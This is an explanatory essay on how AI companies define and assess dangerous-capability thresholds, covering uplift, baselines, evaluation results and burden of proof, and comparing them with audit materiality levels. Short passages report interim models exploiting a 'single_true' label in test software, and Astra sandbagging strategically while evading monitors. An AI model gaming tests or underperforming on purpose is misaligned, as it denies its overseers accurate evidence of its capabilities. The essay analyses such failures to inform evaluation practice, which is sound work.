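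Ratios do have one advantage, because an experiment can usually test only part of an attack, and a ratio measured on one part can carry over to the whole. Suppose a model raises success at a laboratory task from 20% to 40%, and an attacker who succeeds at that task has a 5% chance of completing everything else. The overall chance of success rises from 1% to 2%. The ratio is still 2, but the difference has fallen from 20 points to 1, and the added expected deaths are 100 rather than 2,000. The ratio carries over only if the model gives no help with the other steps. Even so, the example shows that putting a laboratory difference straight into the harm formula can give far too high an answer.

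When the model changes the number of attempts or the damage per success, the harm formula has to compare total expected harm with and without the model, or *N₁p₁H₁* − *N₀p₀H₀*. If a gang attacks 100 companies a year, succeeds 5% of the time and causes $2 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $10 million. If a model automates the work and the gang attacks 2,000 companies with the same success rate, the expected damage rises to $200 million. Uplift in the success rate is still 1 as a ratio and zero as a difference, so a threshold based only on success rates would not count the extra $190 million. OpenAI's wording about bottlenecks to "scaling" cyber operations would probably cover it.

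A model can also increase the harm per success, *H*. In one of Meta's biological scenarios, low-skilled or moderately skilled attackers use a model to make an otherwise low-impact attack worse. That could raise *H* even if the attackers were no more likely to succeed.

Of the four companies, Google comes closest to the expected-harm formula, since its thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". The phrase has at least two readings. It could mean any increase in the probability of a severe event, so that raising the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 1% to 1.1% would be enough. Or it could mean that the added expected harm must itself be severe, and the same increase might well not qualify because it adds only ten expected deaths per attempt. In Google's February 2025 version, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, the test was whether a model could "significantly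 assist" a low-resourced actor and bring about "a substantial increase" in the ability to cause mass casualties. Google has since dropped both qualifiers from its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but hasn't replaced them with a quantity.

Expected harm is the best of the three measures for deciding what to worry about, because it counts what people care about, but it is also the hardest to estimate. Nobody knows how many people will try to build a biological weapon next year, and a company could reach almost any answer by changing its estimate of that number. A sensible compromise might be to set the threshold on the difference in success for a defined group and task, and give rough ranges for the number of attempts and the harm per success. Readers who disagreed with those ranges could substitute their own.

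### Which world to compare with

All three measures depend on *p₀*, which depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures its High biological threshold against "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", the year before it released ChatGPT, and repeated this baseline in its 2026 document. Google measures all its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a world where the best available AI models are those of 2023.

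These baselines can give different results for the same model. Suppose a group's chance of success is 1% with the tools of 2021, 4% with the best AI models of 2023, and 7% with a new model. The new model adds 6 percentage points on the 2021 baseline but only 3 on the 2023 baseline, because the 2023 models already provided the other 3. A company with a threshold of 5 points could report that the model had crossed it or that it hadn't, depending on which baseline year the company chose.

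Anthropic currently gives no baseline for known weapons. The Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025 that Anthropic compared what attackers could do with full access to a model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, and assumed the attackers had funding and up to a year to work. The current row for known weapons omits the 2023 comparison, the funding and the time limit, so it is harder for an outsider to say what result would count as significant help.

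Google's baseline is today's world without generative AI, rather than the world at a fixed date. It therefore includes newer scientific papers, better laboratory equipment and other changes since generative AI arrived. This baseline is hard to recreate in an experiment. Researchers can stop a control group from using chatbots during a study, but they can't remove what participants have already learned from them. Search engines also return AI-written answers now, and much of the web contains AI-written text. A 2021 baseline is hard to recreate for the same reasons, and this gets harder each year.

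A fixed baseline also becomes less informative as models improve. If every leading model of 2026 is far more helpful than the tools of 2021, they all cross the threshold, and it no longer distinguishes between them. They may all still need safeguards, but a company has to rely on a higher threshold to decide which models need the strongest ones.

The alternative is a moving baseline, which compares each new model with everything available when it comes out, including rival models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that Amazon and Microsoft both made such comparisons in 2025, and quotes Microsoft as considering uplift over and above currently available tools and information. A moving baseline becomes a problem when many models each improve a little. Suppose the chance of success is 1% before five companies release models one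 after another, and all five use a cut-off of 5 percentage points.

| Model | Success with this model | Gain over the best rival | Gain over the fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 5% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 7% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 9% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 11% | 2 points | 10 points |

No model crosses the threshold when measured against the moving baseline, but the third and all later models cross it against the fixed one. With ten attempts and 1,000 deaths per success, each release adds 200 expected deaths, and together they add 1,000. Measuring the increase as a ratio would make matters worse, since the first model triples the chance of success but the fifth raises it by only about 20%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep". An auditor would make a similar mistake by excusing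 each new error in a company's accounts because it was small next to the errors already there.

The baseline can also move because one of the tests for Meta's Critical level requires a model to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, this means that if two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model meets the test. Meta's general rule for choosing risks instead uses a baseline of what people could do "without access to general-purpose AI". In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had described Meta as counting other frontier models among the existing tools. The newer wording of the general rule seems safer, provided that Meta also judges "uniquely" against a baseline without general-purpose AI.

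### The case for and against marginal risk

Marginal risk is an appealing measure because it leaves out the danger that other models and tools already pose, and so captures the effect of the company's own decision. If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model won't stop the attack, and will only deprive everyone else of the model's benefits, including people who work on vaccines or defend computer networks.

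Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that developers may be unable to sustain a fixed standard without industry-wide or international rules. It also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so developers who use a baseline from several years ago can blame a model for dangers that would exist without it.

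The argument that attackers could get similar help elsewhere is strongest when anyone can download the other model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Nobody can recall them, so the change to the baseline is permanent. The argument is weaker when the other model runs on a company's own servers, because that company could later add safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that had relaxed its own safeguards in the meantime would then be the easiest source of help.

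Even a model with no new abilities can add risk, because it gives attackers another set of safeguards to try. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding a gap in each model's safeguards. With nine models on the market, the attacker has about a 61% chance of finding at least one gap, and a tenth model raises this to about 65%. The first model added 10 percentage points and the tenth adds only about 4, so a company that looks only at its own model's contribution will see less added risk when more models are already available, even though the total risk is higher.

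Judging models by marginal risk also creates a problem of shared responsibility. Suppose two companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and an attacker needs only one of them. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because the attacker would switch to the other. Yet withdrawing both would prevent the attack, so assessments that are correct for each company separately lead to a bad result for the two together. An irresponsible company can create this situation deliberately or through carelessness, because one reckless release lowers the standard that other companies have to meet.

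Google and OpenAI partly avoid these problems by using different baselines at different stages. They don't consider rival models when judging whether a model has reached a threshold, but they do when deciding how strong its safeguards must be. Google reasons that if other models are just as capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. For similar reasons, it may accept weaker security for a model that is no more capable than less well-protected public models. Google argues that its recommended security levels will do little good unless the whole field adopts them.

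This order prevents a company from using a rival's model to deny that its own is dangerous. If the company wants to cite the rival's model as a reason for lighter safeguards, it has to do so openly. But risk can still rise gradually at the second stage if each developer relaxes its safeguards a little in response to the one before.

OpenAI's protection against this is more detailed than Google's. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the adjustment does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google treats rival models as one factor among several and doesn't set these conditions.

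OpenAI's conditions make it less likely that its standards will gradually weaken without notice, but they don't rule it out. OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully" here or in the threshold, and it doesn't specify whether the increase is measured from the world of 2021 or from the world the day before the adjustment. If it is the latter, a series of small adjustments could each pass. Being more protective than a competitor is also an easy standard to meet if the competitor has almost no protection. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that developers across the industry commit to standards at least as strict as the current ecosystem baseline and share enough information for others to check. That would stop a company that kept the commitment from becoming the worst in the field, but the baseline would still fall if another company ignored it.

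Developers could avoid part of this dispute by publishing two figures, one for uplift over a fixed baseline and one for uplift over the best available rival. In the five-model example, the fifth company would report 10 points and 2 points. The 2-point figure is relevant to whether holding back that one model would do much good. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on detecting outbreaks needs the 10-point figure, which would be the same whichever company released the latest model.

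## How test results become a decision that a threshold is crossed

Companies cannot directly test whether a model crosses a threshold such as helping novices make biological weapons, because they would have to ask novices to make them. They instead test skills that an attacker would need, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. These tests produce percentages, but the thresholds are defined with words like "meaningful", so someone has to judge whether a score means that a threshold has been crossed.

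### From a score to a finding

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, testers first try to get the model's best performance. They use its most capable settings, add the best available software tools, and test a version that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it.

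OpenAI runs automated tests on the model. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts. The company's leaders then approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

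Under the framework, the group makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so an indicative threshold does not settle the decision by itself. The group can decide that a test that produced a high score was flawed, or ask for more evidence even when scores are low.

In biology, for example, OpenAI used four tests of laboratory skill to judge whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the High threshold, which concerns help for novices. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when OpenAI released the model on September 3, reports the tests.

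| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 322 | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 experts) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% (80th percentile of 19 experts) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Obscure practical knowledge | 60 | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
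| Errors in unpublished procedures | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 experts) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four results as above the line and concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat Astra as High.

Astra answered 38 of the 60 practical knowledge questions correctly, and OpenAI counted another 16 as correct because Astra had refused them or deliberately given an incomplete answer. Counting those 16 as correct probably didn't change whether Astra beat 80%. It was right on 38 of the other 44 questions, or about 86%, and if it had done equally well on the 16, its overall score would still have been above 80%.

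The indicative thresholds are based on a small number of people. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of the best two or three, and a different dozen might have moved it by several points. OpenAI also suspects that the last two tests in the table have become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and is considering retiring them. Without those two tests, Astra would have been above one threshold and below the other.

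For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used four tests of biological design, and Astra fell short on all of them. OpenAI says that setting an indicative threshold "is difficult" for three of the four, and it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored well below the indicative threshold on two of these three, so the exact choice hardly mattered. It scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 for predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, and at best 0.45 against 0.75 for predicting which coronaviruses would enter which cells. It came closer on the third, predicting how well altered virus shells would assemble, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 and a simple baseline scored 0.288. If OpenAI had set that threshold at 0.5, Astra would have crossed it.

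Reading what the model did can matter more than its score. In an older test, the model was given groups of five proteins and had to pick out those that would bind to a target. Some interim versions worked out that each group had only one right answer, because a label in the test's software contained the phrase "single_true". This was one reason OpenAI retired the test, even though Astra itself had scored zero.

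A reader of the system card sees the indicative thresholds and the scores at the same time, and has to trust that the company set the thresholds first. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) at least separates the tests that the company used to assess a threshold from "additional informational assessments". This makes it harder to move a test from one group to the other in the next card without anyone noticing.

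### Google's alert thresholds

Google's "early warning evaluations" test a model against the scenarios behind each Critical Capability Level. Google sets an alert threshold to flag when a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. The alert can draw on expert opinion as well as test results, so the threshold isn't necessarily a number.

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level has to be at least as large as the progress a model could make between assessments. Suppose a score of 80% on a test would put a model at the critical level, and scores rise by about 10 points between assessments. If the alert is at 70%, a model that scores 72% sets it off, and Google can prepare before the next model reaches 82%. If the alert is at 75%, the 72% model doesn't set it off, and the next model is already over the critical level.

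Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it repeats the assessment only if their new abilities or better performance could "materially undermine" its reasons for accepting the risk. The safety margin therefore has to cover any updates Google releases without a full assessment.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and writes a response plan. Most plans will focus on safeguards. But if Google judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level, the plan "may include updating the alert threshold".

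This provision is reasonable because Google might have set the alert too low, and an alert that every new model triggers soon stops being informative. Google may also adjust the alert if faster progress means that its safety margin is no longer adequate. But Google decides whether to move the alert after seeing the score that triggered it, and the provision doesn't define "distant" or limit how often Google can use it. In the example above, if Google moved the alert from 70% to 75%, even for sensible reasons, the model that scored 72% would no longer trigger it.

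Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was between the two levels. According to the policy archive ConductAtlas, Google reported in the model card that it had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and that mitigations remained in place. Readers could tell from this that the model was within the safety margin, but not how much of the margin was left.

### Anthropic's move from fixed tests to an argued case

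Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified some of its tests in advance, and they soon became outdated. By October 2024, the company had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy with ones it considered stronger, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. Anthropic also found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as keeping the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

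Version 2 of the policy, published that month, replaced the fixed tests with an affirmative case, in which Anthropic would use whatever evidence it found most informative to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, noted in its review of the 2025 policies that Anthropic preferred this flexibility to having its board approve particular evaluations. The institute found no clear mapping from capability thresholds to specific tests at either Anthropic or OpenAI.

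With an affirmative case, a company can drop a test as soon as it finds that the test is flawed. But the company that wants to release the model also chooses the evidence, and it has not committed to a score that outsiders could hold it to.

The weakness became clearer when Anthropic had to judge whether its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that those tests no longer helped to rule this out. Anthropic turned to surveys of its own staff. None of the 18 people asked about Opus 4.5, and none of the 16 asked about Opus 4.6, thought the model could replace a junior researcher. Their opinion was informed, because they knew the job and used the models heavily, but they also worked for the company that would have to deal with the consequences of a "yes".

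In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to analyze the risks from a model with bad goals. Anthropic did much of that analysis anyway in a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, published the same month. When it released Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable.

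By July the threshold was about the overall speed of AI progress. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross this threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. Four months later, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it had met the threshold.

For automated research, a company's own experience may be better evidence than any test. Google points out that attackers may try much harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model, but that nobody is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does. It may therefore look at how much its models are speeding up its own work. Outsiders can't repeat that measurement, however.

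### What uplift trials have found

An uplift trial matches the wording of a misuse threshold more closely than an exam does. Researchers give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, assign both the same task, and compare the results.

A trial of this kind contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants, only eight to ten in each group, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, while the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had estimated from its threat modelling that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and 2.8 or less would mean minimal risk. The measured ratio was below both figures, but Anthropic considered it close enough that it couldn't rule out that the model needed the stronger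 safeguards.

The upper figure of 5 was a strange choice for this trial, because no model could have reached it. With the control group scoring 25%, even a perfect score by the other group gives a ratio of only 4. Anthropic published the figures together with the results, and outsiders had no earlier document to check them against.

Anthropic ran a virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in its *System Card* (April 7, 2026). *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the card, reports mean scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people who used Mythos Preview as an agent. The ratio is again about 2.5, though the two trials used different tasks and their scores aren't comparable.

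The virology trial also counted "critical failures". People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Opus 4.6. This is a big improvement, but if one critical failure is enough to ruin a plan, a typical plan with 4.3 of them would still fail. A score of 0.68 doesn't mean a 68% chance of success, and doubling the score doesn't necessarily double that chance.

For novel weapons, Anthropic asked whether Mythos Preview could do the work of a leading specialist. According to *CB Threat Models*, the company judged that it could not, partly because the model over-engineered its plans and was bad at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. In a separate trial built around a catastrophic scenario, no participant produced a plan that satisfied the expert graders.

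Judgments like these depend heavily on the experts, and a different panel could reach a different answer. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's conclusion about novel weapons rested mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and found its advice inadequate. Such exercises may well be the right evidence, since good judgment is hard to test with multiple-choice questions.

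Independent testers often have too little time to run an uplift trial. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on October 26, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered a final report on November 13. It ran biology benchmarks and tested the safeguards, but did not run an uplift trial. Recruiting a few dozen novices, giving them a realistic task and grading their work would be hard to fit into 18 days.

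The fast testing was still useful. SecureBio found mixed changes in the model's biological ability, with no clear jump. It also found that an early version, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them.

### When a trial can't settle the question

Chance can strongly affect the results of small trials. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it raises novices' success at a laboratory task by 30 percentage points or more. In a trial with 20 people in each group, five succeed without the model (25%) and ten succeed with it (50%), a gain of 25 points. If one more person had succeeded with the model, the gain would have been 30 points and the model would have met the threshold.

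The company might have happened to put a few unusually able people in one group. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated trials, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For the difference between two success rates, the usual approximation is

*d* ± 1.96 × √(*p₀*(1 − *p₀*)/*n* + *p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n*)

where *d* is the measured gain, *p₀* and *p₁* are the success rates without and with the model, and *n* is the number of people in each group. Here the square root comes to about 0.148, so the interval is 25 points plus or minus 29. The true gain could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to 54 points.

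This trial has not shown whether the gain is above or below 30 points. The company could truthfully announce that it "found no evidence that the model crosses the threshold", and a critic could truthfully reply that the company had failed to rule it out. Whether the threshold is treated as crossed depends on which of them has the burden of proof.

| Rule | What the company checks | Decision |
|---|---|---|
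| Act only if the trial shows a gain above 30 points | Is the bottom of the interval (−4) above 30? | No stronger safeguards |
| Act on the best estimate | Is 25 at least 30? | No stronger safeguards |
| Act unless the trial shows a gain below 30 points | Is the top of the interval (54) below 30? | Stronger safeguards |

A larger trial would help, but if it found the same success rates, the company would need about 670 people in each group to bring the top of the interval down to 30. If the model were much weaker and raised success from 25% to 35%, about 40 people in each group would be enough. Ruling out a threshold takes fairly few people when a model is far below it and many more as the model gets close, which is when the answer matters most.

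The rule also affects a company's incentive to test carefully. A small, sloppy trial rarely proves anything, which benefits a company that needs stronger safeguards only if tests prove danger. A company that needs them unless tests prove safety has a reason to pay for a better trial, because an inconclusive one leaves it with the cost of the safeguards.

A trial can have other errors besides sampling error. Participants might be less determined than real attackers or have too little time. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could underperform strategically without being caught. OpenAI's framework suggests using a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability if sandbagging is a concern. Adding participants would not fix any of these errors, because they would bias a large trial as much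 as a small one.

### Who has to prove what

Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the company had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 under this rule. Its 2026 determinations read more like best estimates. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers. On that evidence, Anthropic would have had difficulty showing that the model was far enough below the threshold, as the 2024 policy required.

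OpenAI's framework has no explicit rule for unclear evidence. The Safety Advisory Group "may" conclude that a model is below a threshold if no test crosses its indicative threshold, and the company promises to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely" to cross. OpenAI went further with Astra in August 2026, when it tightened security because it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. That condition is much easier to meet than "likely", and another team applying the same text could have waited.

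Google accepts the risk from a model if its assessment "indicates" that the model has not reached any of the capability levels. Google acknowledges that assessments often involve some subjective analysis, but its framework has no rule for inconclusive assessments. The alert thresholds partly make up for this, because a model that reaches one gets a closer look before anyone has proved that it is dangerous.

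xAI avoided much of the argument with a number. As the Future of Life Institute describes xAI's 2025 policy, its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the test could check this. But it measures how well a model refuses, and a model could pass while knowing exactly how to make a weapon. The institute also found that the figure wasn't tied to any specific threat scenario.

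### When the evidence is strong

It is much easier to show that a model can do something than that it can't. One working cyberattack proves that the model can carry out that attack, but a hundred failed attempts might only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way.

OpenAI's finding on Astra benefited from this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI reports that Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed.

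Experts then tested Astra against a browser and an operating system, both well protected. Astra built an attack on the browser that could run the attacker's commands on a victim's computer after the victim opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary account to full control.

OpenAI still had to use judgment, because the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the company described only a few. It gave no decisive score and based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole. But two new flaws and a working browser attack are much firmer evidence than a survey or a multiple-choice exam.

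When OpenAI announced the finding, it also said that Astra's safeguards were now sufficient for release. OpenAI may have waited to make the finding until it would no longer block the release. A more charitable explanation is that the early precautions had given the company time to prepare, as they were meant to.

OpenAI's next determinations relied on less direct evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as placing both models at Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement. A model is High for self-improvement if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released at this level, and Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog, gave the company credit "for admitting this rather than dodging".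 He doubted that the models had reached Critical for biology, but he wasn't confident of this and worried that they could tell when someone was testing them.

### Safeguards without a finding

Companies increasingly avoid the hardest judgments about whether a model has crossed a threshold by applying safeguards as a precaution. This practice began with Opus 4, and OpenAI soon adopted it. In 2025, OpenAI took a precautionary approach to biology for GPT-5 while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm (passage preserved by ConductAtlas). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise describes "treating" three models as High in biology and cybersecurity.

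Anthropic did something similar in 2026. According to gentic.news, it found that Mythos 5 could help with known weapons but not novel ones, and still introduced protections for both. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. It kept the same biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the version it released more widely.

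The case for precaution is strongest when the safeguards already exist. OpenAI expects most releases to reuse protections from earlier ones, so treating one more model as High may take little extra work, while wrongly treating it as safe could do a lot of harm. Precaution also lets a company avoid months of argument over whether a gain of 25 points is really 30.

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer networks, and that it expected more of these disruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted. If a company applies such safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, its customers lose some of the model's benefits without anyone becoming safer.

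If a company always treats a model "as High" and never decides whether it is High, outsiders can't tell whether the tests were any good, and the company has no finding to defend. The company may also find it easier to withdraw the safeguards later. OpenAI has already said that laboratory trials could change its conclusion about Astra and biology. Changing it would be reasonable if the trials were large enough to rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, but not if they merely failed to show that it had.

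gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias companies towards "not crossed", because whatever they can't measure counts as an absence of evidence. It suggests intermediate warning levels, which would make uncertainty a reason for caution. Google's alert thresholds are one version of this idea, although the provision for moving them weakens it.

Precaution gets much harder at the highest thresholds. Adding a filter to a model on suspicion is a much smaller step than halting its development, which OpenAI's framework calls for when a model is Critical. In August, acting on suspicion alone, the company paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules. A company that halted all development whenever it couldn't rule out the highest level might have to stop for every new model, since a threshold is hardest to rule out for the models closest to it.

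## How auditors set numerical materiality levels

Every audit has a numerical materiality level, whereas most AI thresholds contain no number. Auditors set this level, which they call overall materiality, as an amount of money before they test a company's accounts. They use it first to plan their work and later to judge the errors they find.

In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2105* (2010), which requires them to express materiality as "a specified amount" but gives no figure or formula. In many other countries, auditors follow International Standards on Auditing 320 and 450, or national versions of them. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025) gives example percentages. It states that an auditor might consider 5% of pre-tax profit appropriate for a manufacturer, or 1% of revenue or expenses for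 a non-profit body, but that higher or lower percentages may also be appropriate.

### From profit to a working level

The auditor first chooses a benchmark, the figure in the accounts that readers care about most. For a profitable company with shareholders, this is often pre-tax profit. The auditor then applies a percentage to the benchmark. For a furniture manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $100 million, 5% gives an overall materiality of $5 million.

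Auditors also need to look for errors smaller than $5 million, because they usually test samples and so will miss some errors, and because several small errors can add up to a large one. The FRC uses the term "aggregation risk" for the chance that the total of uncorrected and undetected errors exceeds materiality. To keep this risk low, auditors use a smaller figure, performance materiality, when they decide which accounts to test and how thoroughly. US auditors use the term "tolerable misstatement" for much the same thing. The manufacturer's performance materiality is $3.75 million, which is 75% of its overall materiality of $5 million.

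The standards give no percentage for this step, so the large audit firms have written their own guidance. The Committee of European Auditing Oversight Bodies (CEAOB, 2022), a group of European audit regulators, collected this guidance from the four largest firms. It found that three gave their auditors a short list of percentages, starting at 50% and going up to 75% at two firms and 90% at the third. Auditors choose a lower percentage if the company has a history of errors, weak controls or high turnover among its senior finance staff. Some firms expect 50% the first time they audit a company.

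A lower working level makes the audit more expensive. In a simplified formula from CEAOB, which assumes that the auditor expects no errors, the number of items to test is

*n* = *B* × *F* ÷ *T*

where *B* is the total value of the items, *F* is a factor that rises with the confidence the auditor wants, and *T* is the largest error the auditor can tolerate. If the manufacturer has $200 million of stock and *F* is 2, the auditor has to test 80 items at a tolerance of $5 million, 107 at $3.75 million and 160 at $2.5 million.

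The auditor also uses performance materiality to decide which accounts to test. If an account is smaller than this amount and nothing else about it suggests a risk, the auditor might not test it. The manufacturer's $3 million of miscellaneous debts could therefore go untested.

The last figure is the level below which errors are "clearly trivial" and the auditor doesn't need to record them. In CEAOB's survey, three of the four firms capped this at 5% of overall materiality, and the fourth allowed up to 10%. For the manufacturer, 5% is $250,000.

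| Level | Calculation | Amount | What the auditor uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | 5% of $100 million | $5 million | Judging the accounts as a whole |
| Performance materiality | 75% of $5 million | $3.75 million | Deciding what to test and how much |
| Trivial level | 5% of $5 million | $250,000 | Deciding which errors to record |

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025) says that "clearly trivial" does not mean the same as "not material". In this example, a $1 million error is immaterial on its own, but the auditor must still record it because it is four times the trivial level.

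### Adding up the errors

Suppose the auditor finds four errors of $1.5 million each. The manufacturer has counted some stock twice, recorded some sales too early, set aside too little for warranty repairs and failed to write off a bad debt. Each error is above the trivial level but well below the others. But all four overstate profit, and together they overstate it by $6 million, which is more than the overall materiality of $5 million.

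The auditor asks the company to correct all four. If the company refuses to correct any of them, the auditor normally concludes that the accounts are materially misstated and issues a qualified opinion, meaning that the accounts are fair except for a stated problem.

If the company corrects only one error, $4.5 million remains. That is below $5 million, but another $500,000 of undetected errors would bring the total to that level. When the total approaches materiality and the risk from undetected errors is too high, the PCAOB's *AS 2810* (2010) requires the auditor to do more testing or make sure that the company corrects enough of the errors. If the company corrects two errors, $3 million remains, which leaves more room for undetected errors.

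Audit firms could treat the $4.5 million differently. Eilifsen and Messier (2015), in *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms*, compared the internal guidance of eight of the largest US firms. They found the guidance consistent on most points, but the firms differed in how they allowed for undetected errors when evaluating detected errors.

Some of the errors in the total may be estimates. If the auditor checks a tenth of the inventory by value and finds $150,000 of errors, a simple projection to the whole inventory gives $1.5 million, and that larger figure goes into the total. If auditors counted only the errors in their samples, a company could improve its result by having the auditor check less.

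Errors below the trivial level can add up to a material amount. The auditor in this example wouldn't have to record an error of $240,000, but twenty-one of them come to just over $5 million. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to set the trivial level low enough that the errors below it would not be material even when combined. If the manufacturer's records contained dozens of errors of around $240,000, a trivial level of $250,000 would be too high.

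Auditors also have to be careful about letting errors cancel out. If the manufacturer overstated both its revenue and expenses by $6 million, its profit would be correct. But if the revenue error was material, the accounts would still be materially misstated under the FRC's standard. Auditors may sometimes offset small errors within the same account, but first they have to consider whether the errors are a sign of others they haven't found.

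### How much the benchmark matters

CEAOB uses an imaginary insurance company to show how the choice of benchmark affects materiality. CEAOB applies four benchmarks that auditors of insurers commonly use, with percentages similar to those it observed in practice. The last column of the table below compares each result with the insurer's profit.

| Benchmark | Amount | Percentage | Overall materiality | As a share of pre-tax profit |
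|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax profit | €2 billion | 5% | €100 million | 5% |
| Revenue | €20 billion | 1% | €200 million | 10% |
| Equity | €18 billion | 1.75% | €315 million | 15.75% |
| Total assets | €300 billion | 0.75% | €2.25 billion | 112.5% |

The highest figure is more than 22 times the lowest. With total assets as the benchmark, the materiality level is larger than the insurer's profit for the year. The company could report a profit of €2 billion after losing €250 million, and the error would only just reach the materiality level. An auditor would surely treat an error that turned a loss into a profit as material, whatever the level. But the auditor might not find it, because most of the income statement would not be tested, according to CEAOB. CEAOB recommends that auditors of banks and insurers reconsider total assets as a benchmark, which auditors had used for 13% of the banks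 and 15% of the insurers in its survey.

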